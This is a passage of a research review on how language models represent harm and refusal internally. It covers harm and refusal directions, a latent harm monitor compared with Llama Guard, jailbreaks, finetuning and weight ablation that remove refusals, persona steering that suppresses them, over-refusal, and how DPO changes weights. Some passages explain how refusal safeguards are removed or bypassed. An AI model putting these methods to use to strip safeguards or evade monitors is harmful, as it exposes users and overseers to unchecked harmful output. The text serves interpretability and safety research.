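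The cosine also varies with depth. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that in Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, it peaked around layer 12 and was lowest between layers 20 and 28. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) studied a multilingual mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its subnetworks for each token. The cosine between the model's harm direction and the change in activations that accompanies refusal was at most 0.10 at every layer. The two studies define refusal differently, so their results don't necessarily conflict.

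Steering didn't separate the harm and refusal directions either, at least when Zhao and colleagues counted only refusals. In Llama 3, adding the harm direction to harmless instructions caused refusal rates of up to 94%, compared with up to 100% for the refusal direction. In Llama 2 and Qwen2, though, the harm direction caused far fewer refusals than the refusal direction. These results are consistent with a harm signal that contributes to refusal but isn't always enough to cause it.

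### The reply-inversion task

To distinguish the two directions, Zhao and colleagues needed a task in which a model that recognises harm should answer without refusing. They put each request in a prompt with a question about whether it could cause harm. For example, the prompt might state that the user wants to kill the lights in their room, followed by the question "Could this user prompt cause harm? Answer 'Certainly' if it could, otherwise 'No'".

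The correct answer is "No", which is also how a refusal might begin. Models often begin with "Certainly" when they comply. Adding a direction that represents harm should change the answer to "Certainly", while adding one that represents refusal should keep it at "No". The table gives the results for Qwen2.

| Request | Answer without steering | Change to the activations | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
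| Harmless | No | add the harm direction | shifts towards "Certainly" |
| Harmless | No | add the refusal direction | mostly stays "No" |
| Harmless | No | subtract the refusal direction | shifts towards "Certainly" |
| Harmful | Certainly | subtract the harm direction | shifts towards "No" |
| Harmful | Certainly | subtract the refusal direction | mostly stays "Certainly" |

A direction that only made the model agree would produce the same results as the harm direction in this table. But in the earlier steering experiment, the harm direction made the model refuse harmless instructions, which a direction for agreement wouldn't do. The two experiments together are therefore much better evidence for a separate representation of harm than either is alone.

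Zhao and colleagues added the harm direction only to the tokens before the question, but added the refusal direction to every token, including the template, because it had almost no effect when they added it to the request alone. This difference in effect suggests that the two directions do different things, but the results in the table reflect both what each direction represents and where it was added. Zhao and colleagues also worded the question differently for different models, because these small models sometimes answered the request instead of the question.

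A later paper, *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026), found that adding a harm direction flipped 33% of Qwen2.5 14B's answers. An initial run on Llama 3.1 8B flipped 23%. A second Llama run, with steering vectors of matched length and random directions as a control, flipped none and moved the answers towards "safe". The causal evidence is therefore stronger for the Qwen models than for Llama 3.1.

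### Latent Guard

If a model's harm signal remains when the model fails to refuse, a monitor could read that signal directly. Latent Guard, the detector that Zhao and colleagues tried on violent passages, does this. It averages the score s over all layers at the last token of the request and flags the request if the average is positive. Zhao and colleagues compared it with Llama Guard 3, an 8-billion-parameter model that Meta finetuned to classify unsafe text.

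For each chat model, the test prompts were ones it had handled wrongly, including successful jailbreaks. Each cell gives the accuracy of Latent Guard, then Llama Guard 3, in percent. Llama Guard 3's accuracy varies between columns because the three models failed on different prompts.

| Test prompts | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Qwen2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks that add a string of text | 100.0 / 100.0 | 91.0 / 99.2 | 100.0 / 97.8 |
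| Jailbreaks that reword the request persuasively | 41.6 / 0.0 | 65.0 / 6.8 | 75.0 / 17.8 |
| Jailbreaks that put the request in a prepared text | 100.0 / 76.0 | 100.0 / 50.0 | 53.5 / 91.4 |
| Harmless requests that the model refused | 100.0 / 84.4 | 78.5 / 50.0 | 91.6 / 50.0 |
| Harmful requests that the model answered | 93.9 / 45.5 | 59.3 / 37.3 | 54.6 / 59.4 |

Latent Guard did better in 11 of the 15 comparisons, tied in one and lost in three. One loss was on Llama 3 and two were on Qwen2, where it missed nearly half of the jailbreaks that used a prepared text.

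These prompts favour Latent Guard somewhat, because its harmful examples came partly from the same collections as the test prompts. The table also leaves out ordinary harmless requests, so it can't show how often Latent Guard would raise false alarms in normal use. On ToxicChat, Llama Guard 3 caught 47% of the unsafe prompts. Latent Guard caught 34% using Qwen2's activations and 32% using Llama 3's, and it wrongly flagged more of the safe prompts than Llama Guard 3 did.

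Llorente-Saguer compared Latent Guard with Llama Guard 3 on direct harmful requests, with each threshold set to flag 1% of harmless prompts. Latent Guard caught 57.6% of the harmful requests and Llama Guard 3 caught 93.2%. Latent Guard therefore isn't accurate enough to replace a trained classifier, but it is useful evidence that a harm signal can remain in a model that fails to refuse.

### Finetuning a model to comply

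Finetuning on a small number of harmful examples can remove a model's refusals. Zhao and colleagues tested whether this finetuning also removes the harm signal. To get compliant answers, they subtracted the refusal direction while a model read harmful requests. They then finetuned the model on 50 to 400 of these request-answer pairs, computing the loss only on the answers.

The finetuned models began to comply with harmful requests that weren't in the training set. But the harm score at the last token of the request hardly changed, even with 400 training examples. This makes sense because training rewards a compliant answer and doesn't require the model to represent the request as harmless. Latent Guard would still flag these requests, since it uses the same score.

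Part of the refusal signal also remained. Zhao and colleagues subtracted the mean activation for harmless requests from the mean for harmful requests that the model now accepted, both measured at the last token of the template. Adding the resulting direction to the activations for harmless requests still caused many refusals, though slightly fewer as the number of training examples grew. Harmful requests therefore still shifted the activations in a direction that can produce refusal, but apparently no longer far enough to cause it.

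This experiment covers three older models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and one narrow kind of finetuning. It doesn't show that the harm signal would survive a much larger training set, long reinforcement learning or training designed to hide harm from a monitor.

Llorente-Saguer's results suggest that the signal also remains when refusal is removed by deleting the refusal direction from the model's weights. In four small models, this edit changed the AUROC for detecting harmful prompts by at most 0.003. But the AUROC was already close to 1, where a moderate loss of signal barely changes it, and harmful prompts were about as easy to separate in the pretrained versions. The information can still be read from the edited models, but the result doesn't show that they use it.

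### What refusal depends on

A model can represent much more about a request than whether it is harmful, possibly including whether an action is fair, honest or cruel. Reblitz-Richardson tested how much of this information affects refusal in OLMo 3 7B, Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, but ran the main causal experiment only on OLMo.

That experiment used pairs of similar requests, such as one for help embezzling from an employer and one for help handling the employer's funds honestly. Reblitz-Richardson replaced activations from one request with those from its partner and measured how two scores changed at the last template token. One score tracked refusal, and the other tracked whether the model was about to approve or disapprove of an action.

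The next step was to replace only part of the activation, namely its component in a moral subspace. This is a small set of dimensions along which moral and morally neutral texts differ. The measure is a ratio:

R = (change in the score after the partial replacement) / (change after the full replacement)

In the first 23 pairs, the full replacement changed the refusal score by 0.083. Replacing only a three-dimensional moral subspace changed it by 0.028, so R was 0.34. Replacing only the harm direction changed it by 0.026, and replacing three random dimensions had almost no effect.

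Reblitz-Richardson then used moral subspaces of increasing size and added more pairs, for a total of 42.

| Moral dimensions replaced | R for refusal | R for moral judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.46 |
| 8 | 0.22 | 0.59 |
| 16 | 0.24 | 0.66 |

Adding dimensions beyond the third increased the effect on moral judgement but not on refusal. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that OLMo's refusal depends on a signal for harm and not on most of what the model represents about morality.

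The evidence that refusal doesn't depend on much of the moral subspace is stronger than the evidence that it depends on harm. The harm direction alone gave an R of only 0.33 for refusal. Even if the harm direction and the 16 moral dimensions didn't overlap at all, together they would account for little more than half of the effect of the full replacement. The rest could come from the topic or wording of the requests, but the experiment doesn't identify its source.

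The difference between refusal and judgement is also uncertain. In a related comparison using the same 42 pairs, the difference in R was 0.21, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.39. Resolving this difference would take about 140 pairs. The judgement values seem to come from a separate set of pairs, so the two columns of the table may not be fully comparable. In a related test with requests of increasing severity, OLMo refused only about 17% of the most harmful ones. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the model's internal refusal score than about its behaviour.

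The other models gave different results. In Llama 3.1, replacing the moral subspace gave an R of 0.85 for refusal and 0.79 for judgement, while replacing only the harm direction gave 0.59 for refusal. Refusal in Llama therefore seems to depend on broad moral information. In Qwen2.5, the same two replacements gave 0.54 and 0.38 for refusal, but 19 pairs were too few to show whether refusal and judgement differed. The evidence for GPT-OSS is only correlational. While the model wrote out its reasoning, its refusal direction had a cosine of 0.49 with the harm direction and 0.13 with the rest of the moral subspace.

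Recognising harm and refusing are less separate in Llama than in OLMo. Removing refusal from OLMo's weights lowered its refusal rate from 25% to zero, while its accuracy on moral judgements stayed near 75%. The same kind of edit lowered Llama's accuracy from 75% to 60%, whereas removing random directions had almost no effect.

### Two places where coverage can fail

A model might decline questions about assault but answer equally harmful ones about terrorism. It may not represent the terrorism questions as harmful, which is a failure of recognition. Or it may recognise that they are harmful, but this doesn't lead it to refuse. Researchers can't tell from the answers alone which has happened, and the two problems may call for different training.

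Latent Guard gives a rough idea of how common each failure is. It flagged 94% of the harmful requests that Llama 2 answered, 59% of those that Llama 3 answered and 55% of those that Qwen2 answered. If its score is a fair measure of recognition, Llama 2 recognised the harm in nearly all the harmful requests it answered, while the other two models failed to recognise it in more than 40% of theirs. The monitor may also have missed some requests that the models did recognise as harmful. *SafeDepth* (2026) gives another example of recognition without refusal. Of 200 harmful prompts, 62 already had a positive danger score at layer 20 but still got a harmful answer.

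Jailbreaks can work by stopping the model from recognising harm or by stopping it from refusing. Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks lowered the refusal score but often left the harm score high, while persuasive rewording sometimes lowered the harm score. Chua and colleagues found that one kind of jailbreak left the refusal signal active before the reply, but the model still complied, so a strong signal along the refusal direction doesn't guarantee a refusal.

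A model can also recognise harm too late, when it is already writing the reply. Chua and colleagues derived a harm signal by averaging activations over the first 32 tokens of the reply and comparing harmful replies with harmless ones. With some successful jailbreaks, this signal was weak before the reply but strong while the model was writing it. Because the signal comes from comparing harmful and harmless text, it may partly reflect the topic of the reply.

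They then finetuned models to strengthen both signals on harmful prompts. If p(harm) and p(refusal) are the cosines of the activations with the two directions, and m is a target value, the loss for a harmful prompt is:

L = max(0, m − p(harm)) + max(0, m − p(refusal))

For example, if the target is 0.5 and the cosines are 0.6 and 0.2, the loss is 0.3, all of it because the refusal cosine of 0.2 is below the target. For harmless prompts, training pushes both cosines down to zero or below. A similar loss applies to the start of the reply. The average jailbreak success rate fell by a factor of about 4.7 in both Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B.

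This is consistent with the original models often recognising harm without refusing. But the loss raises each signal through a separate term and doesn't make refusal depend on recognition. The training also included ordinary examples of refusals, which could explain part of the improvement.

Zhao and colleagues found that in Qwen2, the refusal direction for hate, harassment and violence had a mean cosine similarity of 0.89 with the refusal directions for other categories of harm. The equivalent mean for the harm directions was 0.6. If the categories share most of the mechanism that produces refusals, damaging it could weaken refusals for many kinds of harm at once. A failure to recognise harm may be more likely to affect only one kind.

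## Whether refusal is one mechanism or several

The similar refusal directions in Qwen2 suggest that the model refuses different kinds of harmful requests through one mechanism. But models also decline requests for reasons other than harm, and several later studies have found more than one direction that controls refusal in the same model.

### One direction in 13 models

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. In each model they found a direction that controlled refusal, computed as the difference between the model's mean activations on harmful and harmless instructions. The unmodified models refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions. Ablating the direction made them refuse far fewer and often give unsafe answers. Adding it made them refuse harmless instructions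 too. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

The models' other abilities barely changed. In the largest model of each family, scores on three tests of knowledge and reasoning moved by at most 1.5 points. Scores on TruthfulQA, which includes questions about misinformation and stereotypes, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points.

These results show that each model has a direction with this effect, but not that it has only one. Arditi and colleagues kept the most effective candidate for each model and did not search for others. They call the work an existence proof and say that the direction might represent harm or danger instead of refusal.

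One of the paper's own results also suggests that the direction does not fully explain refusal. With the direction removed, Llama 2 70B gave harmful answers to 62.9% of a set of test requests without a system prompt, but to only 4.4% with its default system prompt, which contains safety guidelines. The system prompt made little difference for the Qwen models. Llama 2 can apparently still avoid harmful answers without this direction when instructed to.

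If refusal depended on a single direction, finetuning that strengthened that direction would improve refusal for every kind of harm the model recognises, even if the training examples were only about assault.

### Cones of refusal directions

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for further refusal directions in Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. They used gradient descent, rather than averaging activations, to optimize each direction so that adding it would make refusal more likely and ablating it would stop refusals of harmful requests without changing the answers to harmless ones.

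They found concept cones of directions with these effects, like the cones that Yu and colleagues found for truth. A cone starts from N perpendicular directions b₁, …, b_N of length 1 and contains every sum

r = λ₁b₁ + … + λ_N b_N

in which no λ is negative and at least one is positive. With b₁ = (1, 0) and b₂ = (0, 1), the cone is the upper right quarter of the plane. It contains (0.6, 0.8) but not (0.6, −0.8), because a negative coefficient could work against refusal.

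Wollschläger and colleagues sampled 256 directions from each cone and ablated them one at a time. They found working cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested. The least effective sampled directions got worse as cones gained dimensions, though more slowly in the larger Qwen models.

A single mechanism can produce a cone of refusal directions. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are the activation's components along two perpendicular directions, b₁ and b₂, and a later layer makes the model refuse whenever x₁ + x₂ is large. Adding b₁, b₂ or any positive combination of them raises the sum, so all of these directions would cause refusal through the same decision.

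Perpendicular directions can also affect each other, because later layers mix them. When Wollschläger and colleagues ablated one refusal direction, a perpendicular one became weaker in later layers, and the reverse was also true. They therefore proposed a stricter test. Two directions a and b are representationally independent if, at every layer in question:

- ablating a does not change the cosine between the activation and b
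- ablating b does not change the cosine between the activation and a

They added a penalty for such changes to the search and found several directions that came close to passing and still affected refusal much more than random directions did. Each new direction had a weaker effect than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating more of them at once had a larger effect, and ablating four was enough to exceed the effect of ablating the difference-in-means direction. This is good evidence that the directions contribute separately.

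But the test follows only the two directions. Even if they are independent of each other, later layers could still combine them into one decision. The search also used the same target answers for every direction, which Wollschläger and colleagues say may have kept it from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

The risk for developers is that finetuning strengthens only one of these signals. The model would then be no more likely than before to refuse harmful requests that don't activate that signal.

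### Eleven kinds of refusal

The directions in a cone all come from harmful requests. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) also studied requests that a model declines for other reasons, such as missing information or an inability to process audio. They computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B. In Gemma, the cosine similarity between the directions for different kinds was typically 0.4 to 0.6, but it varied widely.

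| Refusal directions compared in Gemma 2 9B | Cosine |
|---|---|
| Hate speech and help with crimes | 0.92 |
| Hate speech and unqualified professional advice | 0.75 |
| Incomplete and unanswerable requests | 0.69 |
| Help with crimes and unsupported tasks | 0.48 |
| General safety and incomplete requests | 0.13 |

Sampling error can't explain the low values, since directions from different samples of the same kind had a mean cosine of at least 0.97. Most of the low values come from comparing refusals about harm with refusals about something else. Five of the safety and policy directions have a mean cosine of 0.83 with one another, close to the 0.89 that Zhao and colleagues found between harm categories in Qwen2. Some of that similarity may come from the datasets, because each of the five directions was computed with harmless prompts from a different dataset than the harmful ones. The general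 safety direction, for which both kinds of prompt came from one dataset, has cosines of only 0.51 to 0.73 with the five.

Joad and colleagues then steered with each direction. At the strength they used for Gemma, every direction made the model refuse at least 92% of harmful prompts and 93% of harmless ones. They compare this shared effect to a single control knob. But differences between directions can't be seen when the model refuses nearly everything. At 30% of that strength, Gemma still refused 91 to 99% of harmful prompts, depending on the direction. Its refusals of harmless prompts varied much more, from 38% with the direction for incomplete requests to 82% with the one for professional advice. They acknowledge that the directions have nearly identical effects only in the high-strength limit.

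Ablation separated the kinds more clearly. With a safety direction removed, Gemma refused 0 to 15% of the prompts in the safety and policy categories, but still declined 34 to 45% of the humanising, incomplete, unanswerable and unsupported requests. (Humanising requests treat the model as a person with a body or a past.) Most of the refusal rates for Llama and Qwen on these four kinds were also between about 30 and 50%. However, the prompts were ones Gemma had refused, so Llama and Qwen may have declined fewer of them even before ablation.

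They read the remaining refusals as evidence of further refusal components. But some of these requests may be impossible to answer. If a user asks for a summary but forgets to include the text, even a model with no refusal mechanism would have to ask for it. The classifier that counted refusals often labels such questions as refusals, while human annotators disagree about how to label them.

Joad and colleagues also report that ablating the direction for one kind of refusal rarely stops the other kinds, while ablating a direction from a mixture of all 11 kinds stops 70 to 87% of refusals, depending on the model. But in Gemma, the general safety direction also failed on its own subject, stopping only 2.5% of refusals in the safety and policy categories. The figures for the mixture are the best results from several ways of choosing prompts, and a direction built from a single dataset matched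 the highest. Simple mixtures averaged 35 to 46%. The different kinds of refusal probably share a component, but these experiments depend too much on the choice of prompts to measure its size.

The cosines suggest that finetuning a model to refuse hate speech would also strengthen its refusals to help with crimes, but would have less effect on requests it declines because it lacks information or abilities.

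### Refusal wording

The steering direction also affects the reason a model gives for refusing. Joad and colleagues asked a model how to steal money from an old lady. When steered along the humanising direction, it replied that it wasn't a person and couldn't act in the real world. With the direction for incomplete requests, it replied that it didn't understand. Over 25 harmful prompts per direction, all of Gemma's refusals under the humanising direction cited its own limits. In Llama, safety reasons were the most common under the same direction, at 48%, so the link between direction and wording varies between models.

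Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, changed the wording of Gemma 2 9B's refusals while mostly preserving the refusals themselves. They compared harmful requests with questions about the model itself, such as what its system prompt contains. Adding the harmful-request direction to questions about the model raised the number of safety terms, such as "dangerous" and "illegal", from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens, and the model still refused more than 80% of the questions. Random directions of the same length gave at most 2.16 safety terms per 100 tokens. The reverse intervention had a much smaller effect on wording.

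The directions fitted for the two kinds of refusal were about 75° apart (cosine 0.25). This angle is uncertain because each fit used only 10 prompts per category. For harmful requests, the fitted direction was about 47° from the difference in means computed on the same prompts (cosine 0.68), so the choice of method alone can change a direction substantially.

Ablating SAE features gave better evidence of separate mechanisms. Ablating the features for harmful requests at layer 20 lowered refusals of those requests from 100% to 55% and left refusals of questions about the model at 100%. Ablating the features for questions about the model lowered refusals of those questions to 35% and left refusals of harmful requests at 95%. But much of the drop to 35% came from the model evading questions instead of openly refusing them, and it disclosed little more than before. A developer who counts refusal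 phrases after finetuning could likewise mistake a change in wording for a change in what the model will do.

Joad and colleagues attribute the variety in wording to a shared core of SAE features and a tail of specialised ones. For each of 11 kinds of refusal, they listed the 1,000 features, out of 16,384, that were active more often on refused prompts than on answered ones. At each of three layers in Gemma, between 878 and 893 features were on all 11 lists. The tail includes features for harassment and for requests to transcribe audio.

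The real core may be much smaller. Khindkar and Povarova report only about 91 active features per token in a Gemma SAE of this size. Many of the 1,000 places in the ranking may therefore have gone to features that hardly differed between the two sets of prompts, and tie-breaking could account for much of the overlap. Steering is better evidence that the top features matter, because adding the average direction of only ten features caused widespread refusals, while random features had much weaker effects.

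### Refusals of harmless requests

Models also refuse requests they should answer, such as a request to classify the sentiment of the sentence "How to kill a person?" Researchers call this over-refusal. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, computed a direction in Llama 3.1 8B from harmless requests that the model answered to harmless requests that it refused. Its cosine similarity with the usual refusal direction was 0.41 at layer 17. A similar comparison by Joad and colleagues in Gemma 2 9B gave about 0.1. If both directions represented only the decision to refuse, they should nearly coincide. The low values support Arditi and colleagues' caution that the usual direction may partly represent harm.

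Maskey and colleagues found that mistakenly refused requests stayed close to answered requests for the same task, such as translation, instead of forming their own group. The mistakenly refused requests also varied along more dimensions than correctly refused ones. All 48 mistaken refusals in the main dataset came from two tasks, so that dataset alone is weak evidence about how over-refusal varies between tasks. But the researchers report that the directions for different tasks also separated in a larger set of 12 tasks.

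The table gives refusal rates before and after two interventions.

| Intervention | Mistaken refusals | Correct refusals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 65% |
| Remove the general refusal direction | 25% | 20% |
| Steer separately for each task | 0% | 30% |

Removing the general direction eliminated more correct refusals than mistaken ones. Finetuning that reduced over-refusal by weakening this direction would probably have the same problem. Training on harmless translation or sentiment tasks with alarming content might preserve more correct refusals, although steering separately for each task also eliminated more than half of them.

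### Persona and refusal

A model might compute a refusal signal and still not refuse. Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, studied this using a compliant persona direction, computed from instructions to be compliant or the opposite. Its cosine similarity with the refusal direction was −0.18 in Llama 3.1 8B and −0.28 in Qwen2.5 7B, so adding it does much more than subtract the refusal direction.

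Adding the persona at layer 20 cut refusals of harmful prompts from 97% to 2% in Llama and from 69% to 32% in Qwen. More than half of Llama's outputs became degenerate, mostly incoherent text, so harmful answers rose far less than refusals fell. When Zhong and Li also added the refusal direction to Llama at layer 14, the refusal rate was still only 3%. Adding the refusal direction at layers 22 and 24 instead brought the rate back to 66%. They conclude that the persona acts after the model has computed refusal and stops the model from expressing it.

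The main evidence is that removing the persona direction at layer 20 restored Llama's refusals to 97%. But the direction had been added at that same layer, so removing it there mostly cancels the intervention. Removing it at layer 22 is a more informative test. This restored refusals to 86%, while removing a random direction left them at 2%. A signal along the persona direction can therefore block refusal in the later layers. The experiment doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary conversations, where nobody adds the direction artificially.

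If it happens, finetuning that strengthens only the earlier refusal signal may not protect a model that a prompt has put into a compliant role. The training data would also need to include harmful requests made to the model in such a role.

### How later layers could merge the directions

Distinct directions can have the same effect if later layers combine them. Suppose a middle layer represents harm as x₁ and a lack of ability as x₂, and a later layer computes:

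refusal score = x₁ + x₂

The model declines when the score is above 1. A harmful request gives (2, 0), a request to transcribe a recording gives (0, 2), and an ordinary question gives (0, 0). The directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine similarity of zero, but adding two units of either makes the model decline the ordinary question. If the first direction is ablated, the model no longer declines the harmful request, but it still declines the transcription request, whose score remains 2. If the later layer also sets the wording of the refusal by the sign of x₁ − x₂, the two directions produce different explanations.

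This simple model reproduces the main results of both sides. In it, one direction controls refusals of harmful requests, as Arditi and colleagues found, and several directions have similar effects under steering but different effects under ablation. Wollschläger and colleagues also found direct evidence that layers mix these signals, since perpendicular refusal directions affected each other in later layers. Park and colleagues found the same kind of mixing for harm, where category-specific components pushed later activations towards general harm.

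Khindkar and Povarova tested whether the two routes to refusal merge by repeating their ablations at layers 9, 20 and 31. They favour two separate circuits because the two sets of features had their effects at different depths. But at layer 31, removing the features for harmful requests also made the model more compliant with questions about itself. This would be expected if the routes had merged by that layer, although the estimate comes from very few prompts and its confidence interval only just excludes zero.

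Routes merging into a single direction wouldn't explain every refusal. In Gemma, the most effective direction that Joad and colleagues report stopped 97% of safety and policy refusals but only 41% of other refusals. The remaining refusals could come from a second route, or from requests that the model had no way to fulfil. A better test would use only requests that the model could answer, and ablate a shared direction only in the layers after the routes appear to join. The most plausible reading is that, for harmful requests, several signals feed a largely shared decision. It is still unclear whether other refusals use the same decision.

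In the simple model, finetuning could increase refusals of harmful requests in two ways. It could raise x₁ for requests whose harm the model represents too weakly, which helps only with requests similar enough to the training examples to get the same increase. Or it could lower the threshold, say from 1 to 0.7. That would affect every route to refusal, so the model would also decline a harmless question with alarming words at (0.8, 0), which it used to answer.

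## What safety finetuning changes inside the model

Safety finetuning may teach a model to recognise harms it used to miss, strengthen the link from recognition to refusal, or make it more likely to refuse any request. Researchers can't distinguish these effects by the refusal rate alone, so they compare the model's activations and weights before and after training.

### One request before and after finetuning

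Suppose a user asks for help planning an assault. By the last token of the request, the activations may contain a harm signal of strength h. Later layers can convert this into a refusal signal, and the last layer sets the probability that the reply opens with words such as "I can't" instead of "Sure". A crude model of these steps is:

p(refusal) = σ(wh + b)

Here w is the strength of the link between recognising harm and refusing, b is the model's tendency to refuse whatever the request, and σ is the same function that logistic probes use. Suppose that before finetuning w is 0.5, b is −3 and the assault request has h = 2. The model then refuses with probability σ(−2), or 0.12. The table shows three changes that each raise this probability to 0.73, along with their effects on a weapons request that was not in the training data (h = 1) and on a harmless request (h = 0).

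| Change | Assault | Weapons | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| New recognition: h for assault rises to 8 | 0.73 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Stronger link: w rises to 2 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| Changed output: b rises to 0 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.50 |

A developer who tests only assault requests can't tell these three changes apart, although they lead to very different coverage. Real finetuning can also combine them.

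### Refusals in pretrained models

The LessWrong post *Base LLMs refuse too* reports that pretrained models refused 48% of harmful requests and 3% of harmless ones, while their chat versions refused 90% and 3%. This suggests that safety finetuning doesn't have to build the whole path from recognition to refusal. In the crude model, a rise in b would also have increased refusals of harmless requests, so the unchanged 3% points to better recognition or a stronger link. However, chat training also rewards helpful answers, which could have cancelled out a general rise in refusals.

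In the post's experiments on Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues described controlled refusal both before and after chat training. A steering vector from the chat model's activations could cause or prevent refusals in the pretrained model. For these two models, finetuning seems to have strengthened a link that already existed.

But they may have learned that link from other chatbots, because their pretraining text could include replies written by ChatGPT. LLaMA 1 7B, whose training data predate ChatGPT's release in November 2022, didn't fit the pattern.

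In a comment on *Base LLMs refuse too*, a coauthor reports a result for Pythia 12B, which was pretrained on a public text collection called the Pile. The model refused 13% of harmful requests when the prompt only labeled the two speakers as user and assistant. When the prompt also described the assistant as helpful and polite, it refused all of them, though many of the refusals were incompetent. The weights were the same, so changing how the prompt describes the assistant can greatly increase refusals without finetuning. The comment doesn't give a refusal rate for harmless requests, which a model that often writes nonsense might also refuse.

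The evidence that pretrained models recognise harm is stronger, since harmful prompts were already easy to separate in Llorente-Saguer's pretrained models.

### Small changes across many weights

*A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024), an influential early study, examined harmful output rather than refusals. It measured toxicity in GPT-2 Medium, a small model with 355 million parameters. Toxicity here means mostly profanity, insults and sexual content in the model's continuations of a text.

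They concentrated on the multilayer perceptrons. The output of each one is a sum over its neurons:

output = Σ mᵢvᵢ, where mᵢ = f(kᵢ · x)

Neuron i takes the dot product of the activation x and the direction kᵢ, and a nonlinear function f converts the result into a strength mᵢ. The neuron then adds the direction vᵢ, scaled by mᵢ, to the residual stream. Lee and colleagues trained a toxicity probe on the pretrained model and looked for neurons whose vᵢ pointed the same way as the probe. Some of these neurons promoted swear words, others promoted words such as "hypocritical" and "arrogant", and one promoted sexual terms.

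They then used DPO to train the model to prefer non-toxic continuations. Its toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208, but its weights hardly changed. Each set of weights had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original version, and the toxic neurons still had nearly the same kᵢ and vᵢ. Many small adjustments in earlier layers added up to a shift in x that made the toxic neurons less active. For example, a neuron with k = (1, 1) is active on x = (2, −1), because the dot product is 1. If earlier layers shift x by (−1.5, 0), the dot product becomes −0.5 and the neuron is almost inactive, even though k is the same.

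Lee and colleagues made kᵢ ten times larger for seven of the toxic neurons to show that they still worked, and the toxicity score returned to 0.458. The model could therefore still write toxic text. But amplifying such neurons would probably make any version of the model more toxic, so the experiment doesn't establish that DPO works mainly by reducing their activation.

Yang, Sondej and colleagues, including Lee, later tested this directly in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024). They took the 256 neurons most aligned with toxicity in a pretrained model and set each one's strength to its average after DPO. If DPO worked through these neurons, this should have removed most of the toxicity.

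| Model | Toxicity before DPO | After DPO | Share of the drop from the 256 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 23.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 16.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 3.1% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 2.5% |

The rest of the effect came from small changes spread over all the neurons. Between 52% and 58% of neurons moved away from the toxicity direction, and the others moved towards it. When Yang and colleagues copied only the changes that moved away, toxicity fell about as much as it did with DPO, or more. They split all of these neurons into four groups, based on whether the neuron's direction points towards toxicity and whether its strength was positive before DPO. The copying result therefore confirms that the effect is spread out, but doesn't show that the four groups are natural units.

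They then achieved a similar effect without DPO by changing the strengths of 55% of a model's neurons by 1% each, in whichever direction reduced toxicity. Together, these small changes lowered the toxicity score at least as much as DPO had in all four models, though they also made the text somewhat worse.

Yang and colleagues kept two of the earlier findings, that the weights barely change and that the toxic neurons survive, but rejected the idea that quieting those few neurons explains most of the effect. Both studies are evidence that finetuning changes the model's output. They are weaker evidence about recognition, since the probes already classified more than 91% of comments correctly in every pretrained model.

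The training data may have produced part of the result. Lee and colleagues generated the toxic examples by pushing GPT-2 along the probe's direction, so DPO was likely to move the model away from that direction. Yang and colleagues trained on the same kind of pairs. Preference data from people might change the model differently.

Measuring toxicity along a single direction may also miss differences between kinds of harm. When Yang and colleagues tried several toxicity directions in GPT-2 Medium, the same neuron could reduce toxicity along one direction and increase it along another. Toxicity could therefore fall overall but fall less, or even rise, for one kind of toxic text.

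### Separating unsafe inputs from safe ones

To refuse only unsafe inputs, a model must treat them differently from safe ones, so a uniform shift is not enough. *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (Jain, Lubana and colleagues, 2024) studied how finetuning creates this difference. The researchers trained small transformers on an artificial language in which every input combines an operation with the material it applies to. Whether an input is unsafe depends on the combination. In English, for example, designing a bicycle and recounting the history of bombs are both safe, but designing a bomb is not.

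The models first learned to carry out every instruction. They then learned to answer unsafe inputs with a "null" token, the equivalent of a refusal. Jain and colleagues compared the weights W of individual perceptron layers before and after this step:

ΔW = W(after) − W(before)

Safety finetuning made a small change, ΔW, to the weights. ΔW responded much more strongly to unsafe inputs than to safe ones, and its output lay mostly along directions that the original weights hardly used. Suppose a layer originally outputs (2, 0) for both a safe and an unsafe input. If ΔW adds (0, 1) only for the unsafe input, the outputs become (2, 0) and (2, 1), which later layers can distinguish.

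They also scaled the weight change by a factor α, using W(before) + αΔW. Increasing α from 0 to 1 mostly affected unsafe inputs, as they had predicted. Raising α above 1 made a model trained with ordinary supervised finetuning more resistant to jailbreaks without making its answers to safe inputs worse.

This separation looks like new recognition, and in the artificial language it almost has to be, because the researchers decided which combinations counted as unsafe and nothing before safety training taught the models to distinguish them. A real model has already been trained on a lot of text about bombs, so it may recognize requests about them as harmful before safety training. The separation could also partly represent the refusal, since Jain and colleagues measured it at the tokens where the model produces its answer, and all unsafe inputs have the same correct answer.

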